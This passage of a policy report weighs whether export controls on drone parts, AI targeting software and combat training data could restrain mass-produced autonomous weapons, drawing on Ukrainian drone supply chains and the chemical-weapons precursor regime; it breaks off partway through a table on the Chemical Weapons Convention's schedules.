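# Whether controls on components could restrain mass-produced autonomous weapons

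## What it would mean to control the parts of an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Today, cheap drones are the most likely carriers for such weapons. Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Workshops and factories build most of these drones from commercial motors, batteries, cameras and chips.

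Governments have long restricted precursors, the chemicals that can be made into chemical weapons or explosives. Some arms-control researchers think governments could restrict drone parts in a similar way. Whether that could work depends a good deal on what the controls would have to cover, and the first difficulty is defining that.

### One airframe, several weapons

The term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, as the US legal journal Just Security pointed out in July 2026. Two official definitions are the most influential. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, sets policy for autonomous weapons and for armed platforms that people operate remotely. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In June 2026 the White House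 ordered an update to the directive.

The other definition comes from a group of government experts that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a description by consensus. According to Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), it covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The group's chair stated for the record that the test is what a system can do. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group considered but did not adopt wording about a system's designed purpose or primary function. On that reading, a drone with a fully autonomous mode would meet the description even when a pilot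 flew it by hand.

Both definitions describe behaviour and name no parts. Sari notes that an earlier draft used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, and that the looser phrase that replaced it might cover a distant sensor or a data-processing program merely because it can supply data for a weapon's targeting.

A remotely piloted drone is simpler. A person flies it over a radio link, picks the target and decides to strike. Bondar and Mande call this link the "tether". It is the drone's main weakness because jamming, terrain or distance can cut it, and most drones then crash or drift off course. A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so a hundred drones that take off together, each with its own pilot, are not a swarm.

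The Shrike, a Ukrainian FPV drone, shows how these categories can share an airframe. (An FPV, or "first-person view", drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies through a live camera feed, often as a single-use weapon.) Janes reported that the Shrike's maker, Skyfall, and the Swiss-US company Auterion began delivering 50,000 Shrikes in July 2026 with an added computer and software kit, Skynode S. A pilot flies the ordinary Shrike all the way to the target, but a Shrike with the kit can steer itself through the final approach even when jamming has cut both its radio link and satellite navigation.

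Terminal guidance of this sort does not make the Shrike an autonomous weapon, because a person still chooses the target. DroneXL (2026), writing about a similar Ukrainian module, treats the difference between it and autonomous search and attack as far more than an engineering detail. If onboard software chose the target as well, the Shrike would be an autonomous weapon. If a dozen Shrikes then shared data and divided the targets among themselves, they would also be a swarm. These steps might need a better processor or another radio, but the frame, motors, propellers and battery could stay the same. Other changes are just as easy. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes crews turning one FPV platform into an attack drone, a bomber, a scout or a radio relay by swapping what it carries.

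It is hard to tell how close anyone has come to full autonomy. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and that Russia has come closest with a model known as the V2U. Later in the same paper, they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements can be true only if they use different meanings of "fully autonomous", and this kind of inconsistency is a common problem with the term.

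Controlling parts is difficult because autonomy may lie mostly in software, while the hardware shipped across borders is used in piloted drones, autonomous drones and crop sprayers alike.

### Five ways to restrict a weapon

Governments can ban a weapon outright, limit its use, for instance to certain places or targets, or impose design rules, such as requiring a mechanism that disables the weapon after a set time. They can also require a licence to export any of its inputs that appear on a control list, which defines each item by technical thresholds. Or they can use a catch-all, which requires a licence for a sale because of the buyer or the intended purpose, even if the goods are on no list.

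The Geneva talks have concentrated on bans, limits on use and design rules. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects commanders cannot anticipate and limit. States would have restricted the types of target and the duration, area and number of engagements. The draft also called for weapons that people can deactivate in time or that destroy or neutralise themselves, but it contained no list of parts.

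Groups of states that coordinate export controls draw up lists of controlled inputs. For example, the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among 35 states, lists subsystems and components for missiles and larger drones as well as the complete systems.

Chemical weapons and landmines are the two obvious precedents for restraining a cheap, widespread weapon, but they should not be cited together as support for controlling parts. The relevant agreements are the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, and a 1996 protocol on mines under the CCW, the convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons.

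| Kind of restriction | Chemical Weapons Convention | Mine agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Yes, on all toxic chemicals and precursors except for permitted purposes | Yes, on anti-personnel mines (1997) |
| Limit on use | Narrow: no riot-control agents as a method of warfare | Yes, including marking and fencing of some minefields (1996) |
| Design rules | No | Yes, on detectability and self-destruction (1996) |
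| List of inputs | Yes, three schedules of chemicals | No |
| Control by end use | In part: end-use certificates for some exports to non-members | For whole mines only: no transfers to non-state recipients (1996) |

The mine agreements restricted mines without controlling a list of parts such as detonators, casings or explosives. Any success they had is evidence that bans and design rules can work, but it is almost no evidence of whether controlling a list of drone parts would help.

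The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent, but its ban depends on purpose. Its schedules determine how strictly governments and inspectors watch particular chemicals. Under the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical or precursor is illegal, listed or not, unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose, so a chemist cannot escape the ban by inventing an unlisted agent. A drone treaty based on the September 2026 wording would start from capability, which the experts chose over purpose. To treat a motor or a camera as the convention treats a precursor, states would have to write a separate rule about purpose.

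### What would count as working

Supporters and critics of component controls often misunderstand one another because they have different goals in mind. Controls could have at least five goals: preventing the weapons, capping their number, delaying them, raising their cost and tracing their makers. A control can do well on one and fail on the rest, so each kind of evidence needs to be checked against all five.

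Prevention is the strictest test of a control. The buyers it targets must end up without the weapon, so even a few dozen working drones in their hands would count as failure. Those buyers include criminal groups. In 2025 the Comando Vermelho gang dropped bombs from drones on police raiding its territory in Rio de Janeiro, as Paddy Ginn recounts in a 2026 commentary for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime.

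Limiting the number of weapons is a more modest aim but may matter as much, because cheap drones do their damage through numbers. According to CSIS, Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025 involved about 5,300 Shahed-type drones (one-way attack drones that destroy themselves on their targets) and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. A parts shortage that held Russia to 500 such drones a month would have changed the campaign without stopping the attacks.

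Delay has value only if somebody uses the time to build defences or negotiate. Evidence of delay therefore has to include its length, because the three weeks a factory might lose while finding another supplier are too short for either.

Raising a weapon's cost is the easiest result for a control to achieve, but the importance of doing so is probably also the easiest to overstate. According to RBC-Ukraine, the guidance module that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells for FPV drones costs $50 to $100, less than 10% of the price of a typical drone. If a control doubled the module's price, the price of the whole drone would rise by less than 10%. A buyer of 100,000 drones would notice the increase, but an army seems unlikely to give up the weapon because of it.

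Investigators trace a weapon after the fact. They can follow a rifle across decades by the serial number on its receiver, the gun's core part. Ginn observes that a drone has no such permanent identity, because its owner can replace the airframe, flight controller, radio and software one at a time. Ginn thinks tracers would need digital identifiers, firmware records and purchase histories as well as physical serial numbers. Tracing can still succeed when every other control fails, because an export licence that did not stop a shipment may still record the name of the company that ordered it.

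Results will also differ by buyer. A rule that stops a gang may hardly slow a state with its own electronics industry, so a claim that a control worked is incomplete unless it specifies which buyers were stopped.

### Four positions

The case for controlling scarce components is that the weapons themselves are hard to control. In *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems* (2021), Christian Alwardt, an arms-control researcher at the Hamburg peace institute IFSH, observes that civilian and military drones can look alike and that an owner can remove a weapon or change the software before an inspection. He adds that it is barely possible to count such systems as treaties once counted tanks. Alwardt therefore suggests identifying and regulating the components that give a class of drone its military capability. An international system could track trade in these components. If one buyer gathered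 a critical combination of them, governments would treat it as a sign of a weapons programme and restrict further exports to that buyer.

Alwardt acknowledges that states would first have to agree on which drones and which combinations matter, and that controls can lose their legitimacy if they do not apply equally to all countries. The essay also holds that a drone's military effectiveness comes more from how its technologies work together, above all its software, than from individual components. If so, there may be no key component to control. Even an indispensable component gives no leverage if it is available almost everywhere, as batteries are. Component controls need a chokepoint, a stage of supply with so few producers or sellers that restricting it affects most buyers.

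Advocates of end-use controls accept that the parts are ordinary and look at who is buying them. Ginn notes that existing arms agreements assume identifiable weapons moving through military supply chains, whereas a drone builder can lawfully buy motors, batteries, processors and radios from separate suppliers. The remedy, on this view, is to target the networks that finance, procure, transport and adapt the weapons, with internationally agreed offences for illicit modification and brokering. Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in drone warfare, takes a similar approach in The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?*, relying on ordinary police investigations, cargo inspections and checks on end users. He accepts that specialised AI chips might be a clue that a weapon is autonomous, but doubts that they would prove it, since the same chip could be helping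 a human operator to aim. Alwardt is also somewhat sympathetic to this approach, and suggests that export controllers learn from the general purpose criterion.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty on autonomous weapons and their use, which would not require controls on components such as motors or chips. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) identifies machines that pick human targets as the danger, because it is hard to envisage realistic combat in which they would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that are set off by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase that also appears in the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. It would limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such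 as tanks, radars and warships, since a bus that carried troops in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes.

ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States, among others, say existing law is enough. In November, a CCW conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), states enforce arms control on one another mostly through reciprocity, and agreements are harder to maintain when many actors can get the technology.

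Finally, some would drop controls on parts that are available everywhere. They point to foreign availability, meaning that a buyer can get an equivalent item from a country that does not control it. When a substitute is easy to find, the controlling country loses sales and influence, while the buyer loses little. In the best-known example, the missile regime's rules for years kept the United States from selling its advanced large military drones to any but its closest allies. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems*, China, which is outside the regime, used the opportunity to sell its drones worldwide, and Turkey, unable to import American drones, built its own industry. In 2020 the United States loosened its interpretation of the rules for slower drones, saying it aimed to increase trade opportunities for US companies and strengthen partners'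 security. This history shows that a restriction on finished aircraft backfired, but it is weaker evidence about components, because a country that can assemble a drone may still be unable to make the chips inside it.

These positions overlap more than they appear to. Kallenborn opposes a broad ban on autonomous weapons but thinks the United States should consider binding limits on massive anti-personnel swarms. Someone who would lift controls on batteries may still support refusing a sale to a known arms smuggler. The sharpest disagreement, over whether to control scarce inputs, is largely a factual one about whether drone makers need any part that they could not soon buy elsewhere. The Red Cross's case does not depend on the answer, and end-use control depends more on whether a seller or customs officer can identify the real buyer.

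## Supply-chain analysis: which parts of a drone could be controlled

Supply-chain analysts work out who makes each part of a product, where the materials come from and what a substitute would cost. For drones, their work can show whether makers depend on any part that they could not soon buy elsewhere. Five tests help to tell whether a part is worth controlling:

- The part is specific to the weapon, so a shipment of it suggests an arms factory and not a farm or a film crew.
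- Few companies or countries make it.
- It is hard to replace with something else that does the same job.
- It has little civilian trade. A restriction then hurts few lawful buyers, and there is less ordinary traffic to hide diversion, in which lawfully sold goods pass to a forbidden user.
- It is easy to detect, either at a border or inside a finished drone.

A part can meet one criterion for control and fail a similar one. A chip might come from only one factory but still be easy to replace, because a dozen other chips would work as well. Thermal cameras are not specific to weapons, but far fewer people buy them than buy lithium batteries.

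Which part to control also depends on the aim. A government that wants to cap the number of drones needs to control a scarce part, but a common part is enough to trace their makers if it carries a serial number and somebody recorded the sale.

### Seven parts compared

Much of the public evidence comes from people who are trying to do without Chinese parts. In *Drones*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, Tollast (2025) asked how NATO countries could build multirotor drones, which include most FPV drones, if China restricted supplies. Tollast interviewed 18 experts who design, make or use such drones, and searched open sources, including the marks of origin on chips. The study was meant to help Western drone production, but arms control raises nearly the same question of what happens to a drone maker that loses its usual supplier.

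The interviews followed no fixed set of questions, most of the people quoted are anonymous, and Tollast had no access to commercially sensitive production data. Several interviewees are executives of drone companies outside China, and those companies would gain if governments paid for non-Chinese supply.

The table rates seven parts on the five tests. The ratings are rough and apply to a buyer who wants large numbers of cheap drones.

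| Part | Specific to the weapon | Few makers | Hard to replace | Little civilian trade | Easy to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors and their magnets | No | Magnets yes, motors no | Magnets yes | No | Motors yes, magnets no |
| Batteries | No | Mostly China | Partly | No | Yes, but not their purpose |
| Flight controllers | No | No | No, at a higher price | No | Board yes, origin of its chips often no |
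| Thermal cameras | Partly | Lenses mostly China | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Radios | No | No | No | No | Yes, but not their purpose |
| Onboard computers | No | Only the most powerful | No | No | Yes, but not their purpose |
| Explosive charge | Yes | No | No | Mostly | Yes |

No part passes every test. The explosive charge is the only part that clearly marks a drone as a weapon, but armies have many substitutes for it. Tollast describes drones that carry modified grenades, mines and warheads taken from anti-tank missiles. Limits on explosives might restrain a gang without an arsenal more than an army, but they would affect piloted and autonomous drones alike.

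Radios meet almost none of the criteria for a controllable component. Both armies in Ukraine use the same model of ground controller from a Shenzhen hobby company, and Ukrainians have adapted open-source radio software to work on more frequencies. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable and need no radio.

### What dependence on China amounts to

China supplies about 80% of the global multirotor market, counting both complete drones and components. Tollast takes that figure from a 2024 paper by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a chapter from Stanford's Hoover Institution, puts the Chinese company DJI's share of the global commercial market for small drones at 76%. The second figure covers one company rather than the whole country, so it does not confirm the first, and neither measures how hard it would be to replace any particular part.

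The Hoover Institution chapter helps explain why Chinese drones are cheap. Injection moulding, which shapes hot plastic in ready-made moulds, lowers the price of each airframe but requires a large upfront investment. DJI and its Chinese rival Autel could justify that investment because so many civilians buy their drones. Ukrainian makers lack such a market, so they rely on fibreglass moulding, which takes more labour. Civilian demand therefore makes these drones affordable as weapons, and it also makes their parts difficult to restrict.

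Tollast reports that non-Chinese substitutes for certain drone components can cost up to ten times as much. The figure does not cover whole drones, and it rests on few observations. Tollast attributes it to three interviewees, but the footnote names only two. Michael Dewhirst is a drone expert who also gave the tenfold estimate for magnets. Hong-Lun Tiunn is lead author on a Taiwanese study that found a price gap of up to ten times for video-transmission chips.

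The price gap is smaller for flight controllers, the circuit boards that turn a pilot's commands and onboard sensor readings into instructions for the motors. In 2025 some boards that met American rules against Chinese parts cost over $90, and the matching speed controller cost another $90. A comparable Chinese set cost $70 from a Ukrainian supplier, so the compliant set was a little over two and a half times as expensive.

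Nobody has published a clean comparison of what complete drones cost with and without Chinese parts. Some Ukrainian FPV drones cost less than $500, though that price often excludes labour, explosives and the pilot's equipment. The US Army's 2026 budget request priced a bundle of six small drones with a controller and goggles at $34,846, or about $5,800 per drone. Chinese parts account for only some of that difference, since American labour costs more and production runs are small. But if losing those parts did raise the price of a drone from $500 to $5,000, a fixed budget would buy a tenth as many. An increase that large would in effect cap the number of drones, whereas making one module more expensive would raise the price only slightly.

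#### Magnets

Magnets are the closest thing to a chokepoint among a drone's parts. A drone's brushless motor uses permanent magnets to turn electric current into rotation, and magnets made with the rare-earth metal neodymium are strong enough to let the drone change speed and direction quickly. China produces around 90% of the world's neodymium, according to Tollast. American factories were expected to meet only about 10% of US demand for these magnets in 2025.

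Tollast and Dewhirst estimate that the drone purchases announced by Ukraine and NATO could require about 576 tonnes of magnets a year by 2027. That is almost 30% of Europe's expected annual production of 2,000 tonnes, and the car industry has first claim on the early output.

However, 576 tonnes is small compared with other civilian uses. A wind turbine can contain several hundred kilograms of the same magnets. At 300 kg each, a wind farm of 300 turbines would hold 90 tonnes, about a sixth of the yearly drone requirement. A government could probably refuse magnets to a drone company it had identified. To cut off a whole country's drone industry, it would also have to restrict that country's carmakers and turbine builders, or trust them not to resell.

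The motors are much easier to make than the magnets inside them. A dedicated hobbyist can wind a motor by hand and print its housing. Allan Evans, whose company Unusual Machines sells drone parts, told Tollast that the hard part is making 10,000 identical motors at an acceptable price, which Chinese industry has spent 30 years learning to do. A shortage of factory-made motors could therefore limit an army that wants a million drones but have little effect on a group that wants 50.

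#### Chips

Semiconductors pose a different problem, because many flight controllers run on ordinary chips whose origin is often unknown. The STM32, a widely used processor, comes from the European company STMicroelectronics, which has expanded its production in China. The Chinese firm ArteryTek sells a comparable chip. Tollast cites a 2024 US survey of 200 companies in which 44% could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries.

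If manufacturers do not know where the chips in their own products came from, customs officers are unlikely to be able to find out by inspecting the circuit boards. Investigators who recover chips from wreckage have a similar problem when the markings are missing. Motors can be easier to identify. Some drones that Russian companies advertise as domestically assembled have motors with Chinese brand names on them, so investigators can tell who made the motors, but not who bought them.

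#### Cameras and lenses

Ordinary cameras are getting easier to buy outside China. Sony supplies image sensors for drones that comply with the American rules, and one interviewee described Ukrainian cameras that are built from Japanese components and cost much more.

Thermal cameras are hard to make without China because their lenses use germanium, and China dominates the supply. An interviewee told Tollast that a North American camera maker was having "major issues" getting the metal. South Korea makes infrared sensors for drones but also depends on Chinese germanium. The US Defense Logistics Agency has responded by paying for work on lenses that need less germanium.

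Thermal cameras suit a control list better than most drone parts because a regulator can define them by pixel count. Experts consider image quality good at around 640 by 512 pixels. The Ukrainian-made Kurbas-256 has 256 by 192, about 15% as many, though its good sensitivity makes up for some of the loss. A threshold at the higher resolution would exclude the Kurbas but cover the camera on DJI's Mavic 3T, a commercial drone that sold for around $5,000 in 2022. A regulator would have to decide whether hindering some night attacks was worth requiring licenses for a product also sold to civilians.

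#### Who could impose a shortage

China's government is the one best placed to create a shortage of magnets, batteries and germanium. It has already limited some of these exports, and the Hoover Institution notes that Skydio, the largest US drone maker, had to ration batteries after Chinese sanctions in 2024. A coalition of Western governments could not create such a shortage in Russia, because Russia buys from China. In August 2026 the United States instead relaxed export controls on many commercial drones, their parts and related software, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026).

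Tollast's interviewees thought that building a supply chain able to withstand a Chinese cut-off would take years, which is long enough for negotiation or for better defences. Some gaps in non-Chinese supply are already closing. DJI once dominated gimbals, the mounts that keep a camera steady, but a Vietnamese company now sells them and Taiwanese researchers count them among the strengths of Taiwan's industry. An Australian company has begun supplying a US firm with motors that contain no Chinese parts.

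In August 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, judged that mass-producing autonomous drones would require alternatives to Chinese components that "don't yet exist". This may be consistent with Tollast, who found substitutes on sale, but only in small quantities and at high prices. In mid-2025 the three leading US makers could together produce about 48,000 drones a year, roughly 1% of the 4.5 million FPVs that Ukraine hoped to buy that year. US capacity was low partly because demand was weak, as the US military had ordered only 10,000 drones.

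There is fairly good supply-chain evidence that component controls could cap or delay the production of autonomous drones if China takes part. The same evidence gives poor support for the idea that controls could prevent a formidable arsenal, because even 48,000 drones would be one.

### The scarce parts do the same job in every drone

Drones need magnets to turn their propellers whether a pilot or a program chooses the target, and germanium lenses are equally useful in both cases. If China halved a drone maker's supply of magnets, the company would build about half as many drones but could still make all of them autonomous. A shortage of these shared parts limits autonomous weapons only by limiting drones in general, including crop sprayers.

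Unlike a simple piloted drone, an autonomous one needs additional components, chiefly an onboard computer and its software. The computer is a poor candidate for control. Tollast describes single-board computers that sit between the camera and the flight controller and can handle machine vision, navigation and targeting. Raspberry Pi boards can do this work, and the cheaper Chinese Orange Pi has been found on Russian FPVs. Nvidia's powerful boards have made automated targeting more accessible, but a maker who cannot get one can use a less powerful board. Chips designed to provide proof of how they are used would also not help much if a simpler chip were enough for the mission.

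Restricting radios might even encourage the development of autonomous weapons. Jamming has already pushed armies towards autonomy, and a radio shortage would put the same pressure on drone makers.

*Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, an older study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared controls on AI software, algorithms, data sets, chips and chipmaking equipment, and favoured controlling the equipment. That makes sense for AI systems that need the most advanced chips, but flight controllers commonly use 40-nanometre chips, an old and widespread technology. The Hoover Institution judges that China can already make chips close enough to the leading edge that any Western advantage in drones would probably not be significant before 2030.

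Tollast reports that in late 2025 only a small percentage of the tactical drones in Ukraine could lock on to a target by themselves, and attributes the low share of AI-guided drones to the complexity of training computer vision. The share has probably grown since then, given the tens of thousands of guidance kits on order. But if Tollast is right about the cause, autonomy is limited by a shortage of knowledge, in the form of good data, well-trained models and people who can make them work on cheap computers.

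A maker needs another set of motors for every drone but can copy one trained model onto 100,000 drones at almost no extra cost. Once a buyer has the model, controls on software cannot limit how many weapons the buyer equips with it. They might prevent or delay the first transfer, and perhaps slow the updates that keep the model useful as the enemy changes its camouflage and tactics.

### How export law treats AI software

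Software that recognises targets involves an algorithm, training data and a trained model, and export law may treat each differently. The algorithm is the general procedure by which a computer learns patterns from examples. The training data are those examples, usually labelled with what each one shows. The trained model is the result, and its "weights" are the numbers, adjusted during training, that encode the learned patterns.

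Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has examined when export controls apply to software and technology. The answer depends largely on the definitions of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its lists cover hardware, "software" and "technology", with separate rules for the last two.

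Software needs a licence if a control list describes it by its technical parameters, and it can also need one if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a controlled item. A program that gives a listed weapon a particular function could meet the second condition, although governments differ in how strictly they read the phrase.

Technology means the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. Blueprints, formulae and manuals are the traditional examples, but SIPRI thinks the definition could conceivably include algorithms, training data and trained models. The controls apply only if the information is "required", not merely useful, for a listed item to reach or exceed the performance, characteristics or functions that put it on the list. Information about an ordinary commercial drone that appears on no list therefore does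 not need a licence under this rule.

Both categories have a large exemption for anything "in the public domain". Basic scientific research is generally exempt too, as is software that shops sell to the public without restrictions.

Suppose a company wants to build a drone that recognises armoured vehicles. It might start with a published algorithm for finding objects in pictures. That algorithm has so many uses that it would almost certainly fail the "required" test, and it is in the public domain anyway. The company might then take a commercial model trained on road traffic. This is a harder case, since the model can help with targeting though nobody designed it for that. Finally, the company might pay a contractor to collect thousands of thermal images of tanks, taken from the height at which its drones fly, and label the parts of each tank. Those data are hard to explain except as preparation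 for a weapon.

Brockmann suggests that exporters consider how clear the intended use has become when they work out whether their data or models need a licence. It is hard to tell what raw data are for, but people select, label and augment them with some goal in mind, and the resulting data set reflects that goal. The purpose is easier to identify when arms producers collect their own data or commission a proprietary set, as many do. This method works less well for products designed for many purposes. SIPRI accepts that controls cannot cover every transfer of such general data and models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

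The public-domain exemption is probably the largest gap for cheap drones. A developer who publishes a capable vision model makes it available to drone workshops worldwide, usually without needing a licence. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. There is a good reason for the exemption, since without it a university could need a licence to publish a paper on recognising pedestrians.

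Large AI models also strain export rules because, according to an analysis in Just Security, they can likely produce controlled technical information on request. American rules are designed for separate transfers of fixed information between known parties, but a chatbot can write something new for an anonymous user each time. A drone builder who cannot obtain a controlled program may be able to get help writing a similar one.

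Enforcement would be difficult even with perfect definitions. An AI model usually crosses a border as a download or an email, so there is no physical shipment to inspect. Authorities have to rely on investigations and specialised audits that use digital forensics. Some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

SIPRI suggests that governments could state which uses of AI should trigger controls, perhaps including integration into fully autonomous weapons, and publish guidance on what "required" and "specially designed" mean for data and models. They could also add particularly sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, to the control lists and widen the end-use rules. These catch-all rules currently cover an unlisted model if it is intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, but for other military uses they apply only if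 the destination is under a United Nations arms embargo.

These changes would help honest exporters, who currently have to guess, but would do less to stop a determined buyer with a copy of a public model. A trigger based on fully autonomous weapons would also depend on governments agreeing what those are, and after years of argument the Geneva talks adopted only a description.

### The case for controlling military training data

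Data from combat might still be scarce even if common hardware is too widespread to control and general software is too easy to copy. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, raised this possibility in a February 2026 report, *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. The report is mainly about how the US departments of Commerce, Defense and State divide the work of export control.

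Two summaries differ on how firmly RAND proposes the idea. ThinkTankWeekly's short abstract, *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026), lists a shift in controls from "ubiquitous hardware" to specialised military training data among the report's recommendations. *RAND's message is bracing*, a longer summary that ChatGPT wrote for the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, calls the idea speculative and omits it from the eight recommendations it attributes to RAND. Neither summary is as good as the report itself, but the more cautious reading, that RAND sees data controls as a future option, seems safer.

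According to Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, RAND argues that hardware controls are weak because American rules on AI chips apply only above certain levels of computing power, and the computers that make a drone autonomous often fall below them. Data on flying without satellite navigation, dodging fire or manoeuvring against an opponent have fewer legitimate commercial uses than the hardware, and a buyer may not find them on the ordinary market. RAND therefore sees possible leverage in controlling such data and perhaps also the models that developers train on them.

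Combat data meet the five tests better than almost any physical part. They are specific to weapons, and there is little civilian trade in them. Few organisations hold large amounts, because few have fought a war with drones. The data are also hard to replace, at least for a buyer who cannot stage realistic trials. If poor training data keep a cheap drone from recognising a camouflaged vehicle, withholding good data could delay a new entrant without restrictions on physical parts such as batteries.

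Some evidence also suggests that specialised data have identifiable sellers. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes US companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, that build custom training data for AI developers, and reports that American firms are selling such data to Chinese laboratories. It argues that policymakers who restrict chips have ignored these companies, and that existing US law could stop the sales. The article is about general AI models, so it does not show that a similar trade in combat data exists. But it suggests that a regulator could start with the companies that sell data, since they have contracts, invoices and a reputation to protect.

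The objections are serious, and RAND raises some of them itself. Officials would first have to define military training data, then find a way to recognise it and to tell models trained on it from other models. A video of a truck on a dirt road might come from a targeting programme or a farm survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses dual-use exports for the Commerce Department, would need new expertise, and RAND considers it already short of staff and money.

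Pascal's Chatbot Q&As adds three objections that come from ChatGPT, not RAND. Developers mix data from many sources, so they can rarely attribute a model's ability to one dataset. Others can copy the data or collect them again, which moves the problem elsewhere. An auditor could prove a violation only with intrusive access to a company's records. All three objections are plausible despite their source, and the difficulty of auditing is consistent with SIPRI's findings on intangible transfers.

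Combat data pass every test except detection. A folder of thermal images looks like any other folder, and encryption hides its contents. A licence rule would not let customs services intercept the data as they can a crate of warheads, but it would bind law-abiding companies and create records that could help investigators trace who supplied a weapons programme.

The value of a U.S. restriction on exporting combat data would depend heavily on the buyer. Russia and Ukraine record new combat data every day, so neither needs to import it, and either could share it with an ally without U.S. permission. The buyers most likely to be affected are states at peace and armed groups with little experience of drone warfare. Even for them, the restriction may matter less as simulators improve and more footage becomes public.

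In another RAND study, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) similarly argues that AI controls in general can delay a technology's spread but may not contain it permanently. In the long run, Sytsma suggests, governments should worry less about controlling models than about controlling what people need to do harm with them. For an armed drone, that includes the airframe and the explosive charge. A targeting model cannot hurt anyone until somebody installs it in a weapon, but the weapon's other parts are either too common to restrict easily or already in most armies' arsenals.

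## The chemical weapons record: scheduled precursors, inspections and failures

Governments already control some ordinary goods to keep them out of weapons. Héau, Maletta and Brockmann (2025), in *Export Control*, give the example of a chemical that soap and cosmetics makers use widely and that is also a precursor of mustard gas. The system for controlling such chemicals is the usual precedent for controlling drone parts, and its record goes back more than forty years. Chemical weapons became much rarer over that time, although precursor controls were only one of several causes and perhaps not the main one.

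### Iraq's suppliers and the Australia Group

Iraq began using chemical weapons against Iranian troops in the early 1980s, and a United Nations team confirmed their use in March 1984. Companies in West Germany, the Netherlands and several other countries had sold Iraq precursors and production equipment, often for what Iraq said was a pesticide factory. Many of these sales were legal. Some governments responded with export controls, but their lists of restricted goods differed, so a buyer refused in one country could place the same order in another.

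Australia proposed that the exporting countries coordinate, and 15 of them met in Brussels in June 1985. They became known as the Australia Group, which now consists of 42 countries and the European Union. The group is not based on a treaty and has no inspectors. Members agree on common control lists and apply them through their own export laws. The lists cover precursors, including some that the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules omit, as well as manufacturing equipment, software and technology. The group later added biological items. When a member refuses an export licence, it tells the others, who agree to consult it before approving essentially the same sale.

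The Australia Group was formed too late to keep Iraq from getting chemical weapons, and it did not stop Iraq from making more. Iraq later told UN inspectors that it had produced about 3,850 tonnes of chemical agents, much of it after 1985. It kept buying precursors through brokers and built plants to make its own. One broker, the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat, shipped Iraq over 1,000 tonnes of a mustard-gas precursor.

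Export controls therefore probably raised Iraq's costs and perhaps slowed it down, but they did not prevent it from building a chemical arsenal, and there is no good evidence that they limited the arsenal's size. Tracing shipments was more successful, though slow. Investigators could still reconstruct van Anraat's shipments two decades later, and a Dutch court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes.

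### Three schedules and a general rule

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its members run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW has an Executive Council of 41 governments and a Technical Secretariat, whose staff includes the inspectors.

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* contains the treaty's three schedules and the criteria for adding a chemical to each. Schedule 1, which includes sarin and mustard gas, covers chemicals developed or used as weapons, their close chemical relatives, and precursors one production stage away from them, where these have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers other dangerous chemicals and important precursors that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons, or are used to make them, but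 that industry may produce on a large scale.

A chemical's schedule depends on its civilian uses as well as its danger. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, but it is in Schedule 3, the least strict, because plastics manufacturers need it in bulk.

The convention attaches different duties to each schedule:

| Rule | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
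| Amount that triggers a declaration | Almost any production; no country may hold more than 1 tonne in total | From 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | More than 30 tonnes a year |
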